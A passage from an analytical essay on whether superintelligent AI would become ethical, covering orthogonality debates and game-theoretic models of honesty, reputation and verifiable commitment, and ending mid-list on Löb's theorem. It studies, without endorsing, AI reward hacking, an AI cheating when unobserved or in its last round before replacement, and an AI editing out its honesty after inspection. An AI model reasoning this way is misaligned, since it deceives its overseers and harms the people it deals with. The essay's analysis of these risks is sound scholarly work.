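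He then considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but feels no inclination to do what she says is right. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making real moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people call a duty. So internalism is a view about which judgements count as moral, and it doesn't imply that intelligent agents will make any. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

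Such a machine perhaps shouldn't be called superintelligent, since it can't do something that ordinary people can. But it would be no less dangerous unless the missing ability also made it worse at planning, persuading or designing weapons.

In a passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations may have a common root, so that removing one would seriously impair the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral, but if he is right, most would be unless something went wrong. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and allows that the most intelligent agent might also be the best at moral reasoning. That answers anyone who infers good goals from good reasoning, but it seems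 less effective against Railton if "responding" to ethical considerations includes being moved by them. Dung himself mentions psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists, so they can serve as evidence for both sides. They suggest that a person can understand morality without being moved by it, but also that this may come with cognitive deficits. Much depends on how severe those deficits are, and whether a machine would have them too.

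Dung also has to explain why people so often change their final goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This view of human goals is narrow and makes it hard to explain why someone would starve for a cause. He also suggests, more convincingly, that in many AI systems a process separate from the system's own reasoning fixes the goal. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers choose a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, and the system learns to get a high score. Some programs trained to play video games have become very good at pursuing a pointless goal, such as collecting points by going round in circles forever instead of playing properly.

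The competence argument might still hold here, as Dung recognises. He says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent can't learn certain abilities without particular final goals. A score in a video game can train a narrow skill, but nobody knows whether almost any reward could train an AI to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. Perhaps only rewards that involve getting on with people could do this. Even then, they might not be rewards for treating people well, since a system rewarded for getting strangers to send it money would also have to learn a great deal about them.

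### Petersen's argument from complex goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives the most detailed argument that a superintelligence might reason its way to ethics. He builds nearly all of it from claims that Bostrom accepts. Most goals are too complicated to program in full, so an AI would have to learn them. Petersen thinks that learning a final goal means reasoning about it, and that ethics can enter into that reasoning.

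Even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open what counts as a paperclip. It doesn't specify whether to count a staple, a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap in use. Most importantly, it doesn't specify whether something counts if it could never hold paper because all the paper and all the people have been turned into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to leave people and paper alone.

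It isn't obvious that anything could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen's answer is that a mind can learn final goals by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he may have gained a new final goal or found a better means to happiness. Happiness is so vague a goal that there may be no sharp difference between the two.

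The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any fairly complex goal leaves details undecided.
2. The AI therefore has to learn what its goal is.
3. It learns best by making its beliefs and aims coherent.
4. A coherent agent's plans also fit the goals it will have in future.
5. Its future selves include copies and descendants that carry on the same project.
6. Coherence also reaches backwards, to the intentions of those who began the project.
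7. Those intentions are tied up with everyone else's goals, and making all these goals cohere is ethical reasoning.

Petersen uses the fourth step to reply to Bostrom about Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and so books his surgery for a Tuesday. As the philosopher Sharon Street noticed, when that Tuesday comes it will no longer be in the future, so he will dread the pain like anyone else and cancel. To carry out his plan, he would have to stop himself from cancelling, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag him to the hospital. Petersen reasonably concludes that this isn't good planning, and that some strange goals do make an agent less effective.

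The next two steps go beyond a single agent. A program that can copy itself may see no important difference between its own future and that of a descendant with the same goal. Petersen then counts the program's human designers as its ancestors. The paperclip machine would ask why its designers wanted paperclips, realise that they wanted to hold paper together, and aim to make useful paperclips. Suppose its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. Petersen replies that she too had ancestors and influences, and that the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and those of other people.

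The sixth step, from descendants back to designers, looks the most doubtful, and Petersen says it is his own addition. A machine that wants paperclips has an obvious motive to make its descendants want them, because more paperclips will result. It has no similar motive to serve its designers' purposes. It could understand those purposes without adopting them, just as a shopkeeper's daughter may know that her parents raised her to take over the shop and still choose to become a dentist.

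Petersen could answer that the daughter has settled goals of her own, while the machine is still finding out what its goal is, so its designers' intentions are its best evidence. This answer works if the machine is trying to find out what they meant. Suppose instead that it learns from a reward signal from a camera that counts clips on the factory floor. So far the signal fits two coherent goals equally well: making objects shaped like paperclips, and making paperclips that people can use. The machine may know which goal its designers would prefer, but nothing in the signal gives their preference any weight. Petersen admits that the method of learning values he borrows from Bostrom needs a criterion for which values are right, and that how to specify one is a mystery. If the designers solved that problem and made their own intentions the criterion, the machine might well become ethical, but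 it would do so because they had aimed it at ethics before it started to learn.

The last step has a similar problem. The telephone swindler can fit everyone's goals into a perfectly coherent plan, in which the grandmother wants to help her grandson and the swindler wants her savings. He takes her goals into account as facts without counting them as reasons to help her. Petersen hopes that machines will find distinctions between one agent's goals and another's less natural than we do. But the swindler and his victim don't share a goal, as copies of a program do. Petersen also reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, an emperor who seeks to maximise suffering.

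Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be extremely ethical at about 30 per cent, because each of his claims is plausible but they are much less likely to all be true. If the seven steps above were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 84 per cent to give that figure, which seems too high for the sixth. He also accepts that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that the simple goal of making such paperclips might be enough to produce a superintelligence. That superintelligence would have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we "would still be in serious trouble".

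### Whether a dangerous machine has to be autonomous

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University draws on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who tried to derive morality from reason. In Hooker's view, behaviour is an action only if we can explain it by the agent's reasons as well as by its physical causes. Holding your breath to stop hiccups is an action because you do it for a reason, whereas hiccuping has only physical causes. Hooker would count a household robot as an agent if it could regularly explain its behaviour by giving reasons. For example, it might say it left the dishes unwashed because its joints were rusting and its mechanic had told it to keep away from water.

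Hooker then argues that an agent's reasons must be ones that anybody could act on. If I lie because it is convenient, I imply that anyone who finds lying convenient should lie. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and mine wouldn't work. My reasons for lying undermine themselves. He concludes that they are too incoherent to explain what I did, so my lie was mere behaviour and not an action. By this definition, all actions are ethical, and so is any machine that truly acts.

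Hooker's claim that the telephone swindler never really acts is hard to accept. The police could easily explain his call by his reasons: he wanted money, and he thought the old woman would believe him. He might also have a narrower policy than Hooker's example suggests, such as lying only when hardly anyone else is trying the same trick. Such lies could still work if everyone with exactly his reasons told them. Critics of Kant have long worried that people can tailor their principles in this way. And even if Hooker is right, the woman has still lost her savings.

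A machine doesn't have to be autonomous in Hooker's sense to be dangerous. His example of something that isn't an agent is a mosquito, and mosquitoes kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria. He also imagines a robot that does nothing but destroy the furniture whenever its owner is out of town. Since this isn't an exercise of agency, he says, the owner may lock it in a closet without violating its autonomy. The owner of a destructive superintelligence might be unable to confine it, even though the same reasoning would permit it.

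Müller and Cannon might say that a machine couldn't outwit humanity without the general's ability to weigh up what matters. It would certainly need to change its plans when the situation changed, but a general can do that in an unjust war, for reasons he would never accept from the enemy. Hooker's argument is more useful as advice to designers, and he suggests that autonomy may be the best thing for them to aim for in a superintelligent machine. Whether designers follow that advice is a separate question from whether a machine could succeed without autonomy.

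### Whether intelligence comes with values

As the last section mentioned, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel concludes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that evolved intelligence always comes with values. He argues that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and that natural selection has given animals internal guides that take its place. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Without such guides, he thinks, any intelligence would face the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts and possible outcomes are relevant when there are too many for any computer to check.

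This account of where values come from doesn't cover AI systems that developers train. Heylighen says that language models don't maintain themselves and have no drives of their own, and that their goals come from users' prompts. But he also argues that because they learn from human writing, they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that this helps them focus on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, and that the real difficulty is getting them to intelligently apply the values they have learned.

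He is probably right that a language model would be much less useful if it had no idea what people care about. But people have written sales scripts, propaganda and con artists' memoirs as well as sermons. A model that learns from all of this could use its understanding of what matters to a grandmother to comfort her or to rob her. And if its goals come from prompts, a swindler can give it the goal of defrauding people.

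A model's goals may come from its training as well as from its prompts. Dung points out that developers also train commercial language models by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of their answers. He thinks the reward determines such a system's final goal, to the extent that it has one. This training might teach a model to refuse the swindler's request, or to say whatever people rate highly. Either way, its conduct would depend both on what its developers rewarded and on what it had learned from human writing.

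## How repeated dealings and reputation make cheating costly

Hall argues that a highly capable AI would tend to be honest because it would plan further ahead, and compares cheating to a mistake in early chess programs called the horizon effect. These programs looked only a few moves ahead, so one might take a pawn with its queen without seeing that its opponent would take the queen next. Cheating also brings an immediate gain and a later loss, when someone finds out, and an agent that plans further ahead is more likely to take that loss into account. Hall adds that the loss is more likely when the agent lives among other intelligent agents, because they are better at discovering what it has done.

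An agent doesn't have to foresee exactly how a lie will come out. Hall suggests that it could adopt a general rule, such as "honesty is the best policy", if the rule works well on average across the situations it will meet.

Hall thinks an AI would have more reason to be honest than a human, because its lifespan has no fixed limit. A human embezzler may hope to die before being caught, but an AI can't rely on that, and Hall remarks that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". If a fraud has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance of discovery is about 33 per cent over the 40 years a human might have left, and more than 99 per cent over 500 years. The AI would also lose more future income if it were caught.

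Cleverer observers make cheating riskier only if detection improves faster than concealment, because the cheats will be cleverer too. Hall describes human evolution as an arms race between deceiving others and detecting deception, and he can all too easily imagine the same race among AIs. He hopes that AIs' longer memories and their ability to guarantee their own trustworthiness would give honest AIs the advantage.

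Under the heading "The Bad News", Hall says that AIs may differ in ability far more than people do, and that the differences may depend more on who got an early lead in acquiring resources. He says this could cancel the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocal altruism, which is helping others who will help in return. The threat of retaliation deters a stronger AI from cheating only if the weaker one can carry it out. Hall expects trade to remain worthwhile, though, even between very unequal partners.

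### How likely detection has to be

Hall gives no figures, but a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents can supply some. As before, the temptation *T* is 5 points, the reward *R* is 3 and the punishment *P* is 1. Let *d* be the weight that an agent puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the agent is impatient or might never meet its partner again. Let *q* be the chance that the partner detects a defection. (The simpler calculation near the beginning used *d* for that chance.) If the partner detects a defection, both agents defect in every later round and get *P* each time. Otherwise, they carry on as before.

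1. Cheating once gains *T* − *R* immediately, which is 2 points.
2. A cheat who is caught loses *R* − *P*, also 2 points, in every later round.
3. A point in the next round is worth *d* now, a point in the round after that is worth *d*², and so on. These weights add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), so the whole punishment costs *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*).
4. The punishment comes only with probability *q*, so on average it costs *qd*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*).
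5. Honesty pays when this cost is at least as large as the gain, which means

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*)).

The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to cheat in every round until its partner notices, because after each undetected round the agent faces the same choice again.

When *d* is 0.9, honesty pays if partners detect at least 11 per cent of defections. When *d* is 0.99, 1 per cent is enough. This supports Hall, because a more patient agent has reason to be honest even when its partners miss most defections. When *d* is 0.5, honesty pays only if partners detect every defection, and when *d* is lower, even that isn't enough. Hall counts self-interest among the dangers of AI, but says that it is also useful to a community, because a creature with no interest in its own future is hard to punish.

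A *q* below 1 fits cheating that the victim may not notice, such as a builder watering down the paint, which the owner may discover only if it peels. It fits the basic game less well, because the victim gets 0 points and so knows at once that her partner defected.

The threshold also depends on what cheats can earn elsewhere after they are caught. It doubles if they can earn 2 points a round instead of 1. If they can earn 3, as in the simpler calculation, detection doesn't deter them at all.

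Patience also does little to prevent cheating when the temptation is unusually large. When *d* is 0.99, the whole punishment takes away 198 points. An agent that gets a single chance to take more than 201 points does better by taking it, even if everyone will know. A treasurer who has handled small sums honestly for thirty years may be waiting for a large one to steal, and an AI that runs indefinitely can wait much longer.

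### Axelrod's tournaments

The formula compares honesty with cheating against only one kind of partner. In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested which strategy did best against many kinds. He invited 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs. Each program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the ones used here, and the program with the most total points won. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points from a match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

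The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average of 504 points a match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod sent an analysis of the results to the entrants in a second tournament, which had 63 programs that were not given the length of a match. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod said it won because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy to understand. It never outscores an opponent in a match, but it won by scoring fairly well against nearly all of them.

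Hall concludes from these tournaments that cooperators can prosper among agents that recognise each other, and eventually become impossible for cheats to displace. But the outcome depended heavily on which programs entered. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the first tournament. Its eight nice programs all scored about 600 points against one another, so their ranking depended largely on how they did against two less cooperative entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each kingmaker, while the runner-up scored 601 against one and only 310 against the other.

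Rapoport and colleagues then worked out what would have happened in a tournament with heats and a final, using all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to the final. Tit for tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When only the eight nice programs played one another, tit for tat tied for last place. Still, nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the two-stage tournaments, so the re-analysis weakens the case for tit for tat more than the case for niceness.

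They also ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports do. Tit for tat won none and came last, and this ranking had almost no relation to Axelrod's. Total points seem the better measure for a shopkeeper, who wants to make a profit and doesn't need to make more than each of her customers. But if two agents are competing for something only one can have, such as control of a territory, coming out ahead matters more, and we can learn little from tit for tat's success about how to do that.

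In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament with the entrants' original programs. They ran it 25,000 times because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won another 31 per cent. Every 25 rounds, Borufsen's program checks whether its opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and defects if so. On average, programs in the tournament cooperated 75 per cent of the time. Many entrants knew how well tit for tat had done in the first tournament and had designed their programs to resemble it or get on with it.

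Knight and colleagues then added 209 other programs. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers had trained eleven of the top 16 by automated search instead of designing them by hand. The leaders cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker programs. This is roughly what the selection argument would predict if agents are decent only to those who can retaliate, which would give weaker parties less reason to expect decent treatment.

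### Reputation among strangers

A player using tit for tat discovers a cheat only after being cheated. In a large society, a cheat could keep finding new victims and never meet an old one. Indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, makes this harder. Someone who refuses to help one person may lose the help of everyone who hears about it.

The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled the effect of reputation in 1998. In the simplest version, the helper loses *c* and the recipient gains a larger amount, *b*. Everyone else helps an agent unless they know that it doesn't help others, and *q* is now the chance that they know its reputation. Suppose the agent has one opportunity to help and one occasion when it needs help. If it helps, it gains *b* − *c* overall. If it never helps, it gains *b* only when its reputation is unknown, so its average gain is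 (1 − *q*)*b*. The agent is better off helping when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. If the owner of a ladder loses 1 by lending it and the borrower gains 5, the owner is better off lending it when *q* is above 20 per cent.

Hall expects AIs to be better at this than humans, because they could keep track of many more individuals in much greater detail. That would raise *q*, but only if a bad reputation stays with the agent that earned it. A program that opens a new account whenever its old one has too many complaints keeps *q* close to zero, no matter how good everyone's records are.

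Records also have to include the reasons for what people did. If I refuse to lend my ladder to a notorious cheat, an observer who counts only refusals will think worse of me too. Others may then refuse to help me and damage their own reputations. To prevent this, observers need to know whom I refused and what that person had done, so the system needs more information than the formula implies.

A reputation also reflects only the conduct that people report and others care about. A shipping company can have an excellent reputation with its banks while treating its crews terribly, if the crews have nobody to tell.

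### Stable arrangements that are unfair

Repeated dealings can make honesty stable, but they can also make many other arrangements stable. This result is known as the folk theorem. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, they can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the game allows, provided that each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In this prisoner's dilemma, any player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting, so an arrangement only has to give each player slightly more than that.

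Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. The first averages 1.5 points a round and the second averages 4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get only 1 point a round. When *d* is 0.9, the exploited player does better to accept the pattern than to break it. The same patience that would keep a trader honest also keeps a shopkeeper paying protection money, because the shopkeeper is punished for "cheating" if the payments stop.

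In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that impose such terms automatically. One version depends only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only it cooperated, 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated, and 0 if both defected. Whatever the opponent does, the strategy's average score in a long match exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.9 points a round and the extortioner about 3.7.

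Extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two of these programs meet, each must score three times as far above 1 as the other, so both can only score exactly 1. If successful strategies multiply, extortioners increasingly meet each other and earn 1 point a round, while pairs of cooperators earn 3. Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies from this mathematical family, and several others, to Axelrod's second tournament. Members of the family finished throughout the ranking, and the overall winner was a generous one, which tolerates some defection instead of enforcing a larger share for itself.

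This should discourage extortion in a population of similar AIs that often meet. But a single AI with no equals would never meet another extortioner like itself, so it could negotiate separately with millions of people and keep getting 3.7 points from each of them, unless enough of them accepted a loss to make it stop.

### Errors, false accusations and last rounds

Tit for tat works poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a very long match with occasional random errors, they average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

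When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. The winner cooperated only 61 per cent of the time. They note that many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if he had announced that there would be errors. Forgiveness stops accidental feuds, but it also reduces the penalty for deliberate cheating, particularly for a cheat who can pass it off as a mistake.

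False accusations weaken the incentive to be honest in another way. Suppose partners wrongly condemn an honest agent with probability *f* in each round, and condemn a cheat with probability *q*, in both cases for good. A condemned agent gets 1 point a round. Compared with that, honesty is worth 2/(1 − *d* + *df*) points in total, and constant cheating is worth 4/(1 − *d* + *dq*). Honesty pays when the first figure is at least as large as the second, which means

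*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*.

When *d* is 0.99 and there are no false accusations, the threshold is 1 per cent, as before. If honest agents have a 5 per cent chance of being condemned in each round, the threshold rises to 11 per cent, and it cannot fall below 10 per cent however patient the agents are. An agent that expects to lose its reputation anyway has less reason not to cheat. A long-lived AI among suspicious and careless observers would therefore have much less reason to be honest than Hall's argument suggests. He may be right that more intelligent observers would help, but they would have to make fewer false accusations as well as catch more cheats.

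Cooperation also depends on whether the agents know when their dealings will end. A self-interested player defects in the last round because the other player can't retaliate later. If both players know this, cooperating in the second-last round can't earn cooperation in the last, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod's first tournament had this weakness because everyone knew that matches lasted 200 rounds. He removed it from the second by concealing the length.

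The full chain of reasoning requires each player to be confident that the other will follow it, and some doubt may keep them cooperating for a long time. Defecting in the last round doesn't require that confidence. An AI that knows its operators will replace it on Friday is in its last round on Thursday, unless it cares about something its conduct will affect after that. An AI that expects soon to need nothing from anyone is in much the same position, even if it will exist for centuries.

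### What narrow models do to trust

In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers worries about agents that rely on game theory with too narrow an idea of what is at stake. For Kuipers, trusting someone means making yourself vulnerable to them because you expect them to behave well. Every agent has to reason with a simplified model of the world, and an agent whose model gives no value to trust may conclude that it should exploit a partner because the partner has trusted it.

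His example is the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. The police question two partners in crime separately, and defecting means testifying against the other. An agent that cares only about its own years in jail will testify.

The victims of such reasoning become less willing to trust others and may never again trust the agent that exploited them. Others hear about it and offer the exploiter fewer chances to cooperate. If enough agents reason this way, trust, which their own success requires, declines throughout the society, and people stop undertaking projects that depend on it. Kuipers adds that most people can notice and correct a failing model, but that AI developers seldom build this ability into their systems.

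His remedy is to include trustworthiness in what the agent maximises. In the example, he adds one point for keeping silent and subtracts one for testifying, which makes silence the better choice whatever the partner does. He prefers this to relying on repeated play. He calls results about repeated games fragile, because they differ between finite and infinite series of games and often assume the agents play the same game every time.

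If the extra points are an estimate of the business an agent will lose by getting a bad reputation, they are a simpler form of the earlier calculation, and the agent should leave them out whenever its reputation is safe. If they mean that the agent values being trustworthy for its own sake, they would make its conduct much more dependable, but only because its designers gave it that value. Kuipers defends the points by comparison with poker, in which a good player has to judge whether an opponent is the sort of person who bluffs. But a card cheat makes the same judgement, so the comparison gives an agent more reason to take an interest in other people's character than to improve its own.

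The decline of trust may also do little to deter any particular cheat. Suppose a fraud earns the cheat 2 points but takes 100 points from a society of 1,000 agents by reducing trust. If everyone bears an equal share, the cheat loses only a tenth of a point. Every agent could calculate its own interest correctly and the society could still end up with no trust. Kuipers recognises this when he compares trust to a common resource that people exhaust by pursuing their own interests. Cheating can therefore limit itself before it ruins everyone only if cheats suffer some loss of their own, such as punishment or exclusion.

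### Honesty while someone is watching

Psychologists at Newcastle University put a picture above the price list of their department's unattended coffee service, showing flowers in some weeks and a pair of eyes in others. Hall reports that they collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes. He takes this to show that people have an honesty mechanism that crude signals can switch on and off, though one department's coffee money isn't much evidence.

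An AI that could accurately estimate its chance of being caught would know that a picture can't detect cheating. Hall expects AIs to need the inner restraints that override a person's judgement less than humans do, because wider experience will let them foresee the consequences of their actions. But those restraints also stop people from cheating when there would be no consequences. "Honesty is the best policy" is good advice for someone who can't tell which lies are safe, but an agent that can tell has a selfish reason to be honest only when a lie would be risky. Greater foresight could therefore make an AI less honest in private.

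Repeated dealings and reputation therefore give a self-interested agent reason to behave well towards those who might notice what it does and respond. When *q* is zero, any agent that gives the future even slightly less weight than the present does better by cheating. The formula also has no term for the victim's loss. In the payoff table she gets 0 points when her partner defects. If she lost 1,000 points instead, the threshold at a *d* of 0.9 would still be 11 per cent.

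## Trustworthiness that others can check

The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by working together on both days. But once the first harvest is in, the farmer who received help has no selfish reason to return it. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help, so both lose their crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the story to introduce a version of the dilemma in which one player moves first. Reputation won't help the farmers if they will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened. But the farmer whose corn ripens first could save his crop if he really were someone who returns help, and his neighbour could see that he was.

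An agent may therefore gain from being disposed to cooperate even when no one is watching, but only if others can recognise that disposition. The selection argument assumes they can, because it includes the claim that ethical agents can tell who is unethical.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argues that such a disposition is in the interest of whoever has it. He is answering Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who accepts that making agreements is rational but doubts that keeping one is rational when breaking it would benefit him more.

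Gauthier compares a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the larger payoff, with a constrained maximiser, who gives it up to cooperate on fair terms with others disposed to do the same. The constrained maximiser defects against everyone else. She may have acquired this disposition for selfish reasons, but she will keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit her more, so her cooperation is not merely instrumental.

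Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty. He uses a single prisoner's dilemma to derive the condition under which constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets *u*₂ if both cooperate and *u*₁ if both defect. The share of constrained maximisers in the population is *r*, the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate is *p*, and the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one is *s*. In all other cases both players defect.

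1. If nobody recognised anybody, everyone would get *u*₁.
2. A constrained maximiser gains *u*₂ − *u*₁ when she and another recognise each other, which adds *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) on average.
3. She loses *u*₁ when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which takes away (1 − *r*)*su*₁ on average.
4. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u*₁ when he exploits someone, which adds *rs*(1 − *u*₁) on average.
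5. Constraint pays when *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*su*₁ > *rs*(1 − *u*₁). Dividing both sides by *rs*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives

*p*/*s* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)).

If *u*₂ is 2/3 and *u*₁ is 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained agents (*r*) | *p*/*s* must exceed | Limit on *s*, even if *p* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 47% |
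| 0.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9% |

Constrained agents can benefit from constraint even if they are fairly poor judges of character when they make up nine-tenths of the population, but they must be very good judges when they make up only a tenth. Suppose they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and fall victim to straightforward agents 20 per cent of the time, so that *p*/*s* is 4. Constraint then benefits an agent only if more than a third of the population is already constrained. The argument is therefore strongest where ethical agents are already common, and it gives the first few little reason to become ethical.

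In a talk, Hall describes a "moral ladder" in Axelrod's experiments, in which the strategy that does best is often slightly nicer than the population around it. The nicest strategies appear late in the process, and he says they "get eaten alive" if they are put back among the earlier ones. He thinks an AI that understood this would look for other nice AIs and deal mainly with them.

Adapting Gauthier's formula shows how much this would help. Suppose only a tenth of agents are constrained, but they arrange to have half of their meetings with each other. Straightforward maximisers then meet a constrained agent only about 6 per cent of the time, and the ratio of *p* to *s* that constraint requires falls from 11 to about 1.2. But the constrained agents first need a way to find each other. This might be easy for copies of one AI, because each could recognise its own program, but it would be harder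 for honest AIs from rival companies.

The formula also assumes that an agent can know *r* before choosing its disposition. Franssen objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not to two rational actors who confront each other. If both are still choosing, each one's best disposition depends on what the other chooses. Constraint never helps against someone who is certain to be a straightforward maximiser, since it brings only the risk of exploitation. Two people who each expect the other to be a straightforward maximiser can therefore both be right, even if both would have done better as constrained maximisers.

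### Keeping the disposition when the time comes

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this brings the highest utility an agent can practically attain in dealing with them. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The second step is harder to accept. Once the first farmer's corn is in the barn, he gains nothing more from his disposition to return the help, and he would be better off staying in bed the next day. If he can reconsider then, his neighbour has to worry that he will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when ignoring it would bring some benefit. It finds such dispositions more convincing as a way of designing agents, because an algorithm can fix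 in advance what the agent will do.

Hall thinks evolution gave people strong emotions partly for this purpose. Someone with a thirst for revenge will sacrifice a great deal to pursue a wrongdoer, even with nothing to gain, which deters anyone who knows what he is like. Hall doesn't expect anger to work as a guarantee for an AI that can modify itself, because the AI could edit the anger out. He suggests that an AI could instead publish the source code of its utility function and keep the rest of what it knows private. Other AIs could then see its goals and decide whether to trust it.

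Hall compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a glass box containing a thousand dollars. An extremely reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the glass box. The money is already there or not when the player chooses, which makes taking both boxes tempting, but a player who could visibly bind himself to leave the thousand dollars would find the million. Hall thinks an AI that could bind itself in this way could cooperate profitably in the many prisoner's dilemmas of ordinary life.

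He also expects self-improving AIs to keep the ability to give such guarantees, because it is too valuable to give up. That seems plausible as long as they need partners. But his objection to anger applies here too, because an AI that can edit out its anger can also edit out its honesty after an inspection. A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover later versions of the AI as well as the one inspected.

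Hall asks his readers to choose between a world where everyone, including them, is constrained to be honest and one where everyone can cheat. He would choose the first, as most people probably would. But a cheat would prefer to be the only one who can cheat, so a system of guarantees has to stop him from achieving this by faking his own guarantee.

### Programs that read each other

If agents are programs that can read each other's code, they can base their choices on what they find. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied such programs, which can get stuck in a way that people don't. Suppose one program runs the other to see what it will do and then does the same, while the other runs the first and does the opposite. Each has to wait for the other's answer, so they may loop forever without choosing. Two programs that try to copy each other can get stuck in the same way.

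The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the loop in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's text, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one. A simple example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, it works like this:

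1. Two players both submit the program. Each copy finds that the texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3 points.
2. One player considers submitting a program that always defects, hoping for 5 points.
3. The texts would no longer match, so the other player's program would defect too, and the would-be cheat would earn 1.
4. Any other replacement would also fail to match and would earn 1 at most. So neither player has a reason to switch.

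This produces cooperation between strangers in a single round, without reputation or later punishment. But it is very fragile. If one player adds a blank line to their program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) searched for a mathematical proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy, and defects against one that always defects, because no such proof exists. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no program can exploit FairBot.

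The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets a copy of itself, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement "both copies cooperate".
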